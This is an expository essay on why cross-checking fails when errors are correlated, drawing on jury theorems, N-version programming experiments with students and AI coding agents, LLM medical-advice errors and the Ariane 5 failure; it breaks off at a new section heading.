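# Cross-checking among independent specialists versus correlated errors in a single model

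## Why a second opinion helps only if it can fail differently

Cross-checking means having a second party examine a judgement, so that a disagreement between the two exposes an error. A pharmacist who reviews a doctor's prescription is cross-checking, and so are twelve jurors who vote on a verdict that one judge could have given. Cross-checking protects against mistakes only to the extent that the parties make different ones. This is now a practical concern for AI because a single model can do work that used to pass between several experts, and a mistaken belief in that model can affect any part of the work where it is relevant.

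*Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two language models answered exam questions about reviving newborn babies three times each, a week apart, in August and September 2025. Asked in English about the volume of the flush that goes with a dose of epinephrine, DeepSeek-R1 was wrong all three times and ChatGPT-5 was right all three times. A nurse who doubted DeepSeek's first answer and asked again the following week would have received another wrong one. When the question was in Chinese, DeepSeek was right every time and ChatGPT was wrong in two of its three runs. ChatGPT's failure is much easier to catch, because anyone comparing its three answers would have seen that they could not all be correct.

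DeepSeek's mistake in English looks like a systematic error, which recurs whenever the same question is asked, rather than a random error, which varies between attempts. An accuracy score does not distinguish the two. Two models could each get 10% of their answers wrong. If one errs at random, one time in ten on any question, taking the majority of three attempts cuts its error rate to 2.8%. If the other always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, its error rate stays at 10% however many attempts it makes.

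To measure this distinction, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took a model's default answer to a factual question, drew fifteen more answers with some randomness, and counted an error as "self-consistent" if all sixteen answers meant the same wrong thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of very different sizes, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A common detection method, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, worked well on the varying errors but performed at about chance on the self-consistent ones. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the frequencies are dated, but the detector's failure is still relevant because a method that looks for variation cannot find an error that doesn't vary.

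An integrator is a person or system that combines knowledge from several fields into one judgement. A family doctor can be one, though here the integrator is usually a single broad AI model. The older arrangement is a team of specialists, each with deep knowledge of one field and limited knowledge of the others. Both arrangements have a weak point, which a drug interaction can illustrate. ASHP's *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients*, a 2023 press release from the American pharmacists' society, describes how researchers asked ChatGPT whether the COVID-19 antiviral Paxlovid interacts with verapamil, a blood-pressure drug. ChatGPT answered that no interaction had been reported, but the combination can lower blood pressure too far.

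If an integrator holds that belief, every patient on verapamil who catches COVID-19 gets the same bad advice, and there may be no colleague to object. If a team treats the patient instead, the infectious-disease doctor knows Paxlovid and the cardiologist knows verapamil, but the patient is protected only if one of them knows enough about the other's drug to see the danger. Specialists in different fields can check each other only where their knowledge overlaps. In a team of five, where each member knows one field well and one neighbouring field well enough to object, a typical claim has two competent judges and three people who must take it on trust. The integrator knows something about both drugs, so it could notice an interaction that both specialists would miss. Whether that makes up for the missing second judge depends on how often the second judge would have made the same mistake.

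### Two judges and one false claim

That last quantity has an exact formula. Let two judges examine the same false claim. The first accepts it with probability p1 and the second with probability p2. Let r be their error correlation, a number from -1 to 1 for how far they tend to be wrong on the same items, with 0 meaning no linear association. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both accept the claim as

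p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

The product p1·p2 is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The square root is the product of the two judges' standard deviations, and multiplying it by r gives the covariance of their errors, which is the extra overlap due to correlation. For two judges who each accept 10% of false claims, the square root is 0.09, which gives these results:

| Error correlation r | Both accept the false claim | Share of one judge's errors that the other exposes |
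|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 between the two judges' errors nearly quadruples the number of false claims that get past both, compared with independent errors. At a correlation of 1, the second judge catches nothing the first one missed.

The second judge's accuracy matters as well as its independence. If the first judge accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 30%, with independent errors, 3% get past both. If the second judge also accepts only 10%, but its errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the first's, 2.8% get past both. So a checker chosen for being different can do slightly worse than a more accurate one that resembles the first judge. Accuracy also limits the damage, because the two judges can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of judges with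 error rates of 10% and 5%. Both are wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent and 5% of the time at worst, so two pairs of judges with the same error rates can differ tenfold in how many errors get past both.

Whether comparing two models' answers reveals an error depends on which models are compared. In March 2026 Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, asked five language models, once each, about taking the HIV drug rilpivirine with antacids. The reference answer called for a gap of four hours. ChatGPT recommended two hours and Doubao "more than 2 h", while DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen answered correctly. Of the ten possible pairs, six would have disagreed and prompted somebody to look the matter up, and three would have agreed on the right answer. The remaining pair, ChatGPT and Doubao, would have agreed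 on a gap that was too short, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation to a patient who had only those two answers.

This is why we can't infer the error correlation from the rate of agreement. Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without an answer key by asking judges about both a claim and its opposite. A judge who accepts both that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger must be wrong once. In their hypothetical example, two judges assess 100 such pairs of statements. Both accept the false statement in ten pairs, and in six of those ten they also accept the true one. Those six contradictions prove a shared error even to someone who doesn't know which statement is true. In the other four, both judges accept the false statement and reject the true one, so their answers look the same as those of two judges who know the subject. The method therefore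 misses coherent false beliefs, the kind an integrator would apply everywhere.

Disagreement is more informative, but it does not show which source is wrong. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT-5 with UpToDate's rule-based interaction checker on the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients. ChatGPT-5 raised 726 serious alerts, 349 of them for drug combinations with no interaction listed in UpToDate. It also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate classed as major. Checkers that work so differently often disagree, and a pharmacist still has to settle each case. The researchers treat UpToDate as a comparator, not as the truth.

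### How many votes a panel is worth

The classical argument for adding more judges to an unreliable pair is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern form. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance exceeds one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The chance of a correct majority then increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of twenty-five 98%.

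Both assumptions matter. If each of nine voters is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 10% of the time, so voting improves accuracy only when the voters are right more than half the time. Independence is harder to secure than it looks. A secret ballot keeps voters from influencing one another, but their errors can still be correlated, because the same persuasive but mistaken witness may have convinced all of them.

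The cost of correlation again has a formula. Take k judges, each pair of whom has the error correlation r. The variance of their average vote is (1+(k−1)r)/k times the variance of a single vote. For n independent judges it would be 1/n times the variance of a single vote. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, the number of independent judges who would carry as much information as the correlated panel:

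k / (1+(k−1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies this formula from survey statistics to panels of AI models. With nine judges and r = 0.39, the average correlation Kohli measured in one such panel, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.39 = 4.12, so the nine votes count as about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps. Five judges already count as 1.95 votes, a hundred would count as 2.5, and the total can never exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

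The effective number describes how much steadier an average vote is than a single vote. It does not mean that two of the nine judges judge independently while the other seven copy, so nobody could pick out two useful judges and dismiss the rest. The discount for correlation applies to unanimous votes as much as to split ones, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out for a panel of ten AI judges worth about 3.5 independent ones.

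### When the answers are numbers

Many judgements are estimates, and people combine estimates by averaging them. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the rule for this case while studying committees of neural networks, though it holds for any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

Here the spread, which they call the ambiguity, is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The rule above follows from writing each estimate's error as its difference from the group average plus the group average's difference from the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over the group, the cross term vanishes because differences from an average add up to zero.

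Suppose the true value is 100, and three panels of three people estimate it.

| Estimates | Average | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 100, 116 | 102 | 118.7 | 114.7 | 4 |
| 110, 112, 114 | 112 | 146.7 | 2.7 | 144 |
| 90, 100, 146 | 112 | 738.7 | 594.7 | 144 |

The people who guessed 90, 100 and 116 are individually not much better than those who guessed 110, 112 and 114, but their average is far better because they missed in different directions. The second group has a common bias of 12, which averaging would not remove even with a thousand more estimators who shared it. Steyvers and Miller, in *Cognition and Collective Intelligence*, make the same point about human judgement: uncorrelated errors tend to average out in a group, and systematic ones do not. The last panel shows why disagreement should not be valued for its own sake.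 The wild guess of 146 made the spread enormous but raised the average error by even more, so the group ends up exactly as wrong as the one with the common bias.

An observer can calculate the spread without knowing the truth. Since a squared error cannot be negative, the average squared error is always at least as large as the spread, so wide disagreement proves that somebody is badly wrong. Close agreement doesn't prove that the estimates are right, though someone who saw only the estimates would probably put most trust in 110, 112 and 114. Krogh and Vedelsby remark that a million identical networks hold no more information than one of them. They trained five networks on a simple curve, and at each step asked for the correct value at whichever of 800 random points the networks disagreed about most. The networks learned the curve better than they did from points picked at random. This is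 a sensible way to choose points when only a few can be checked, but it favors other points over those where all the networks make the same mistake.

### Where shared errors come from

Correlation has causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. Four are worth keeping apart: common difficulty, common information, common training and communication.

People can make the same mistake without copying one another. Steyvers and Miller give the example of people deciding whether Chicago is the capital of Illinois. Most may say yes because Chicago is the city they have heard of, and only a minority may know that the capital is Springfield. When a question leads people toward a particular wrong answer like this, separate judges will fail together more often than their average error rates suggest. Asking more people of the same sort makes the majority more reliably wrong, whereas asking a resident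 of Springfield would help because they would know the capital.

Common information produces shared errors even among excellent judges. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror sees the hair and reasons well from it to the wrong verdict. In their model, jurors learn about the facts only through shared evidence. They prove that as such a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the evidence misleads in one case out of ten, and each juror has a 70% chance of reading it as an ideal observer would. Nine jurors then reach the correct verdict about 82% of the time, instead of the 90% expected under Condorcet's theorem, and no jury of any size can exceed a limit of 90%. In the misleading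 cases, a larger jury is more likely to convict the wrong person. Getting past the limit requires new evidence, because adding jurors who look at the same hair doesn't make it less misleading.

Common training affects how judges interpret any evidence they get. Two doctors who learned from the same textbook may share its omissions even if they never meet or see the same patient. The philosopher Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, describes a teacher who explains some topics clearly and others confusingly, so the students tend to get the same problems right and the same problems wrong. Among AI models, the counterpart would be shared data and training methods. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, which hints at how strong the effect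 is. The reversal that Xu and colleagues saw when they changed the language of a question may also come from training, as they suggest, but a single question is weak evidence.

Communication, the most familiar cause of correlated errors, can spread knowledge as well as mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability, so the leader's mistakes can become the group's. But a cardiologist who mentions the danger of combining verapamil with Paxlovid helps colleagues who didn't know about it avoid that error. In the formula for two judges, communication can lower p1 and p2 while raising r, so shared errors may become more or less common.

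It is hard to tell why two models make the same mistake. ChatGPT and Doubao may have both given the shorter interval for rilpivirine because they were trained on similar text. But Huang and colleagues had left internet access on, so a misleading web page could explain the match equally well.

### Agreement that was certain in advance

Often nobody knows what causes a correlation or has the track record needed to calculate r. Barnett proposes a test that applies even then, which is to ask how likely it was in advance that the second opinion would match, given the first. If the match was certain, the two opinions count as one.

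Barnett's central case concerns judging the sex of chickens. Dawn uses the bird's head movements, while millions of other people use its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody can misapply either of them. A chicken walks by, Dawn judges it female, and the millions judge it male. The size of the crowd adds no evidence, because once one person has applied the strut method, everyone can predict what the rest will conclude. Male and female should therefore be considered equally likely. The crowd's opinions are redundant because they are predictable, whether people copied one another or never met and each discovered the method alone.

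The philosopher Jennifer Lackey had denied that dependent opinions are worthless in this way. If Chad copies an answer in a logic exam from Beth after looking over her work or satisfying himself that she is reliable, Lackey thinks his agreement adds something. If he copies blindly, she thinks he is too irrational to count as Beth's equal, so we can dismiss his agreement without a special principle about dependence. Barnett accepts much of this and explains it with the same test. Chad's agreement carries some weight if he sometimes corrects what he copies, because he might have disagreed, but it adds nothing if he always keeps the copied answer, however long he studies it. The chicken case is harder for Lackey because everyone in it is equally rational and accurate, yet the number of people who agree still makes no difference.

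Suppose Beth is right five times in six, which justifies 83% confidence in any answer of hers. If Chad blindly copies her answer, their agreement still justifies only 83%. If he checks her answer, catches half of her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer, their agreement justifies 91%. If he works alone, is also right five times in six, and makes his errors independently of hers, the odds that both are right rather than both wrong are 25 to 1, so their agreement justifies about 96%.

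High agreement alone doesn't show dependence, since two students who are each right on five-sixths of the questions must agree on at least two-thirds of them. Barnett therefore defines independence relative to the truth, by asking whether, if a claim is false, learning that Beth accepted it makes it more likely that Chad accepts it too. This test applies directly to the cases above. A match is predictable when a model is rerun on the same question with its randomness switched off, and when a cardiologist approves whatever the infectious-disease doctor writes about Paxlovid.

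Barnett also describes an arrangement better than independence. If Beth and Chad have complementary skills, so that at least one of them is strong on every question, they will rarely agree on a wrong answer, and their agreement can justify more than 96% confidence. For two judges who each accept 10% of false claims, the lowest possible error correlation is about -0.11, at which they never accept the same false claim. Specialists in neighbouring fields might come close to this, provided each knows enough of the other's field to attempt the whole question.

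## Programs written separately from one specification

Communication seems to be the easiest cause of shared errors to remove, because the judges can work apart. N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, applies this idea to software. N teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions then run on every input, and a voting mechanism picks the majority output.

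Unlike copies of a machine part, which may wear out at different times, copies of a program all have the same software faults, so a backup must contain different code. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one in a million. Because of these potential gains, some advocates suggested that the individual versions would need less testing.

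### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program was a small part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It took up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checked fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Counting intermediate results, each run produced 241 yes-or-no answers. The students all wrote in Pascal and could consult any reference book but not each other.

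Each student received fifteen worked examples for debugging, and the finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same fault from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million new random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 answers to an input differed from the reference program's.

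The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs, and the average was about 700 failures in a million. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the programs failed independently, the probability of a joint failure would be 1 minus the probability that no program fails, minus the probability that exactly one does, both calculated from the programs' individual failure rates. This gives about 127 inputs in a million, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post. The observed number was ten times as large, about 100 standard deviations above the expected one.

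Some pairs were far more alike than this average suggests. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. Since the Irvine program failed only 936 times, we would expect less than one shared failure by chance. The error correlation between the two programs works out to 0.59, even though their programmers studied on opposite sides of the country.

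Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Some of the others were simple slips, such as one programmer typing y[i] instead of y[j] in a formula, which made the program fail 1,297 times. The shared faults were mostly subtler. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are on a line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 of the inputs where the second failed.

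Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This works in exact arithmetic, but a computer's rounding can make it give the wrong answer in borderline cases. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times. Programs with the same mistake can therefore fail on mostly different inputs, because the rest of the code also affects which inputs go wrong.

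Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic, not to the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. In a questionnaire, the students named similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with other programs.

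### The dispute

Avizienis, a professor at UCLA, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment in several papers. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first publishing the result.

The critics said that other experiments had come out differently. In a UCLA study with six programs in six languages, the researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because voting breaks down whenever programs fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that too. The UCLA group had published no failure rates. Knight and Leveson also doubted that the six programs were very diverse. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed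 the algorithms, and the testing involved comparing the programs with one another, which cannot expose a mistake they share.

Critics also complained that students had written the programs casually and that 200 test cases were far too few. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 cases, and that the finished programs were more reliable than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates. They also doubted that more testing would have made the failures independent. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson studied eight programs and found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind joint failures. A plausible reason is that testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

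Joseph also objected to the definition of failure. If three programs are wrong in three different ways, he argued, the voter detects the disagreement and doesn't output a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result when one is needed has failed too. Whether that counts as failure depends on the application, since a railway signal can safely turn red when its programs disagree, but an interceptor that does nothing is useless. The objection made little difference to the experiment, though. Voting separately on each of the 241 answers gave the same results as before, and when the answers are yes or no, two programs that are wrong about the same one must agree.

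The objection to using students is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson accepted that professionals might produce different results, but they saw no obvious reason to expect fewer joint failures. The UCLA experiments had also used students. The best evidence for Knight and Leveson's view came from a NASA group led by Dave Eckhardt, which collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent. Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to that group.

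### Why working apart is not enough

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained how programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Their explanation requires only that some inputs are harder than others, not that the programmers shared a textbook or teacher.

If we pick a program at random from all those that people might write for a given specification, it fails on any particular input with some probability q. If we pick a second program independently, the two failures on that input are independent, so both programs fail with probability q². We don't know in advance which input will come next, so the chance that both fail on a random input is the average of q² over all inputs, written E[q²].

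One program fails on a random input with probability E[q]. Anyone who assumed independence would therefore expect both to fail with probability E[q]². To see the difference, write out the variance of q, the average squared distance of q from its own mean:

Var(q) = E[(q − E[q])²] = E[q²] − 2·E[q]·E[q] + E[q]² = E[q²] − E[q]²

Rearranging gives the result:

P(both fail) = E[q²] = E[q]² + Var(q)

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if q is the same for every input (apart from inputs that never occur). So unless all inputs are equally hard, programs written independently will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

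Suppose q, the chance that a program fails on a given input, is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A single program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs, or one in 1,000. If two programs' failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. Instead, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many. When one program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the other program's chance of failing on it is 10% rather than 0.1%.

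The error correlation in this example is only about 0.1. For two judges who each accept 10% of false claims, even a correlation of 0.3 made joint errors slightly less than four times as common as they would be if the judges erred independently. The same correlation multiplies joint errors by a larger factor when individual errors are rarer, because independent errors would then coincide much less often. A correlation that hardly matters among mediocre judges can therefore invalidate the case for a highly reliable system.

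Voting still helps in this example, but much less than it would if failures were independent. A majority of three programs fails on 2.8% of the hard inputs, which is 0.028% of all inputs, compared with 0.1% for a single program. That is an improvement by a factor of 3.6, whereas independence would have given a factor of more than 300. In another example, Eckhardt and Lee assumed programs that fail on two inputs in 10,000 and wanted a system that fails less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but with the spread of difficulty they assumed, seventeen are needed. On inputs that more than half of all programmers would get wrong, adding programs makes the majority less reliable.

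These results are averages over all the pairs that might have been written. A particular pair may fail on entirely separate inputs, but the model cannot predict this, so somebody would have to test the pair.

### Making different things hard

If shared difficulty is the problem, teams could use methods that make different inputs difficult. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller worked out this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). One team might use a different programming language or a different way of testing from the other. Let qA be the probability that a random program written with method A fails on an input, and qB the same for method B. Then

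P(both fail) = E[qA]·E[qB] + Cov(qA, qB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, and the pair then does better than it would if the failures were independent.

In the example above, suppose that programs written with method B also fail 10% of the time on 1% of inputs, but that only half of these inputs are hard for method A. Joint failures then fall from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. If no input is hard for both, the two programs never fail together. On average, a mixed pair is also at least as good as the two unmixed kinds of pair, because

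½(E[qA²] + E[qB²]) − E[qA·qB] = ½·E[(qA − qB)²]

and the right-hand side cannot be negative.

A project can't count on a benefit from using two different methods. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that we hardly ever know which inputs a method makes difficult. If method B is much worse than A overall, two programs written with A may still be the better pair. Littlewood and Miller found a positive covariance in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in another experiment, where researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived.

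Different methods can even make a majority vote worse. Suppose only three inputs are difficult. Programs written with method A always fail on inputs 1 and 2, those written with B on 2 and 3, and those written with C on 1 and 3. Each program handles one of these inputs correctly, but a vote among one program from each method fails on all three, because two of the programs are wrong each time.

### The same task for AI agents

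In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them write and run programs. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Each of the 69 resulting configurations had one attempt at the original specification. Twelve produced no usable program, five produced programs that crashed, and four produced programs that failed at least one of the 200 acceptance cases. The researchers tested the other 48 programs on a million random inputs.

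Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed. At least two of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates how similarly many of the programs behaved, because one outlier failed 10,469 times, and its chance overlaps with the other programs account for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. The 13 Pascal programs alone had 419 joint failures, compared with about 3 expected.

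Most of the overlap came from a geometry mistake in two conditions that involve checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program can wrongly conclude that they don't fit. The mistake turned up in all three languages. In 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using a different agent system helped only a little, with identical failures in 55% of faulty pairs from different systems and 65% of those from the same system.

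Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 groups never failed. The composition of the pool explains much of this improvement. In 10,296 of the groups, at least two members were flawless, so the majority could not go wrong. The outlier alone contributes 218 to the single-program average of 387, and voting removed most of its errors. The remaining failures came mainly from the circle mistake, which voting could not fix if two of the three programs shared it.

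The human and AI results look like this side by side:

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Languages | Pascal | Pascal, Python, Rust |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program, in a million inputs | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per group of three | about 40 | 131 |

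The experiments differ too much for this table to show whether the agents or the students were more independent. The agents' joint failures exceeded the expected number by a factor of less than 4, compared with 10 for the students, which suggests that the agents were more independent. But voting cut the agents' failures by a factor of 3 and the students' by about 17, which suggests the opposite. One experiment had 48 programs, which form 1,128 pairs that could fail together, and the other had 27, which form only 351. Pooling three languages also changes the mix of programs, and the expected number depends heavily on the single worst program in each pool.

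The failures are not quite comparable either, because each experiment counted disagreements with its own reference program, or oracle. Ron and colleagues wrote a new one in Python. Some programs by Gemini, Google's model, disagreed with it because the specification doesn't say how to measure an angle, and rounding made the two methods give different results in borderline cases. Another oracle might have accepted those programs. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs from a distribution that Boeing engineers considered realistic, while Ron and colleagues sampled the possible inputs uniformly, which affects how often hard cases come up. The comparison does support the more modest conclusion that neither the students nor the agents failed independently, and that mistakes in geometry caused joint failures in both groups.

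### Twelve models, 224 problems

A single specification may be unusual. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models attempted each problem five times in each of five languages and with each of three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem.

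They measured the benefit of voting by dividing the actual gain in reliability by the gain that independent failures would have brought. For example, if independence would have added ten percentage points and voting added four, the score would be 0.4. Groups of three programs scored 0.43 and groups of five scored 0.44. The chance of passing every test rose from 88% for one program to 90% with three and 91% with five.

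When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the score was only 0.27 for groups of three and 0.24 for groups of five. Mixing languages or prompt styles made much less difference than mixing models. An integrator that tries to check itself by solving a problem several times therefore gets roughly a quarter of the protection that independent attempts would provide, even with some randomness in its answers and different instructions.

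It is less clear how much of the shortfall is specific to AI. The calculation of the independent gain treats all the tests as equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that unequal difficulty is enough to make anyone's programs fail together. Human programmers might also have scored well below 1 on these problems, but the study did not include any. The comparison between one model and several is more informative because both are tested on the same problem. The researchers also left out problems that were too easy or too hard for most of the programs, and most of the models were small or are now outdated, so the reliability figures are weak evidence of how current models perform on everyday work.

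The researchers also read roughly 650 partly correct programs to find out why they failed. For one problem, which required checking whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying flaw: they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. The test results alone made these programs look more diverse than they were. Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest or smallest values allowed, than on ordinary ones.

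### Not independent, but still useful

Writing several versions of a program can reduce failures even when the versions don't fail independently. In the 1986 data, a single student's program failed about 700 times in a million, and a vote among three failed about 40 times, a reduction of about 94%. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed only about once in a million.

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several versions are more reliable than one "good" version and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failures are expensive. This is plausible partly because a single program gets harder to improve as it gets better. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Finding such faults one at a time takes an enormous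 amount of testing, whereas a second version may mask many of them at once.

*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports a counterargument about cost from the computer scientist Lui Sha, who compared spending a fixed budget on one program with dividing it among three and almost always favoured one. Littlewood and colleagues find too little evidence to settle the question. They also warn that the benefit holds only on average, since some groups of three in the 1986 experiment were less reliable than some of the single programs.

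AI has made it easy to produce extra versions, which weakens Sha's argument, but it has also made it easy to try many models and keep the best. In the Coimbra-led study, the most reliable pair of models reached 97%, while GPT-OSS, the stronger model in that pair, reached 98% alone. Anyone who knows which model is best for a task may get better results by using only that model.

Acceptance tests can miss faulty programs. All 48 agent programs passed 200 random tests, including one that later failed 10,469 times in a million. A program with that failure rate has about a 12% chance of passing 200 such tests, and one that fails on the 419 inputs behind most of the joint failures has a 92% chance. A user who picked a single program after acceptance testing could have ended up with the outlier, but no group of three that contained it failed more than 419 times.

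## Backup systems in rockets, aircraft and nuclear plants

Most backup equipment is less varied than the programs in these experiments. Engineers usually install two or more copies of the same part so that one can take over when another breaks, and they call this redundancy. Copies protect well against wear and random defects, but badly against a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several copies.

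### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. Its two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement, had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the main computer would switch to the other if the first failed. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, both systems shut down, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

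According to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the shutdown began when the software in each unit tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number that was too large into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, which rose much faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4, the older rocket from which the software came. When the conversion failed, the unit stopped its processor, as its specification required after any such error. The backup stopped first, and the active unit followed one 72-millisecond cycle later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the engine nozzles swung to their limits.

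The conversion was part of a routine that aligned the unit before launch and had no use in flight. On Ariane 4, letting the routine run on for a while had allowed the launch team to resume the countdown quickly after a late pause. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need this, but its engineers kept the feature, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

The engineers identified seven variables whose conversion might fail. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners agreed to this at several contractual levels, and also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three variables against the trajectory. The source code did not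 explain the decision, so outside reviewers were unlikely to question it, and the simulations of the whole flight used software models in place of the real units. A ground test that fed simulated flight data to a real unit would have exposed the fault. All the major partners and some external experts took part in the reviews, but more reviewers could not have helped much unless someone compared the assumption about the three variables with the new trajectory.

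The designers had prepared for random hardware faults, for which it makes sense to switch off a unit and use its twin. On this flight, the policy switched off two units without physical faults. The board wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until accepted methods show that it is correct. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* also includes a rule that no sensor should stop sending its best available data.

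Separately written software might have saved the rocket, since a second team might have protected all seven conversions or used a larger integer. But that team would have worked from the same specification, which omitted the trajectory and included the instruction to stop after an error. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. Every fault the researchers found by comparing the programs came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Five faults appeared in only one program, and two appeared in two.

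### A flood and a single sensor

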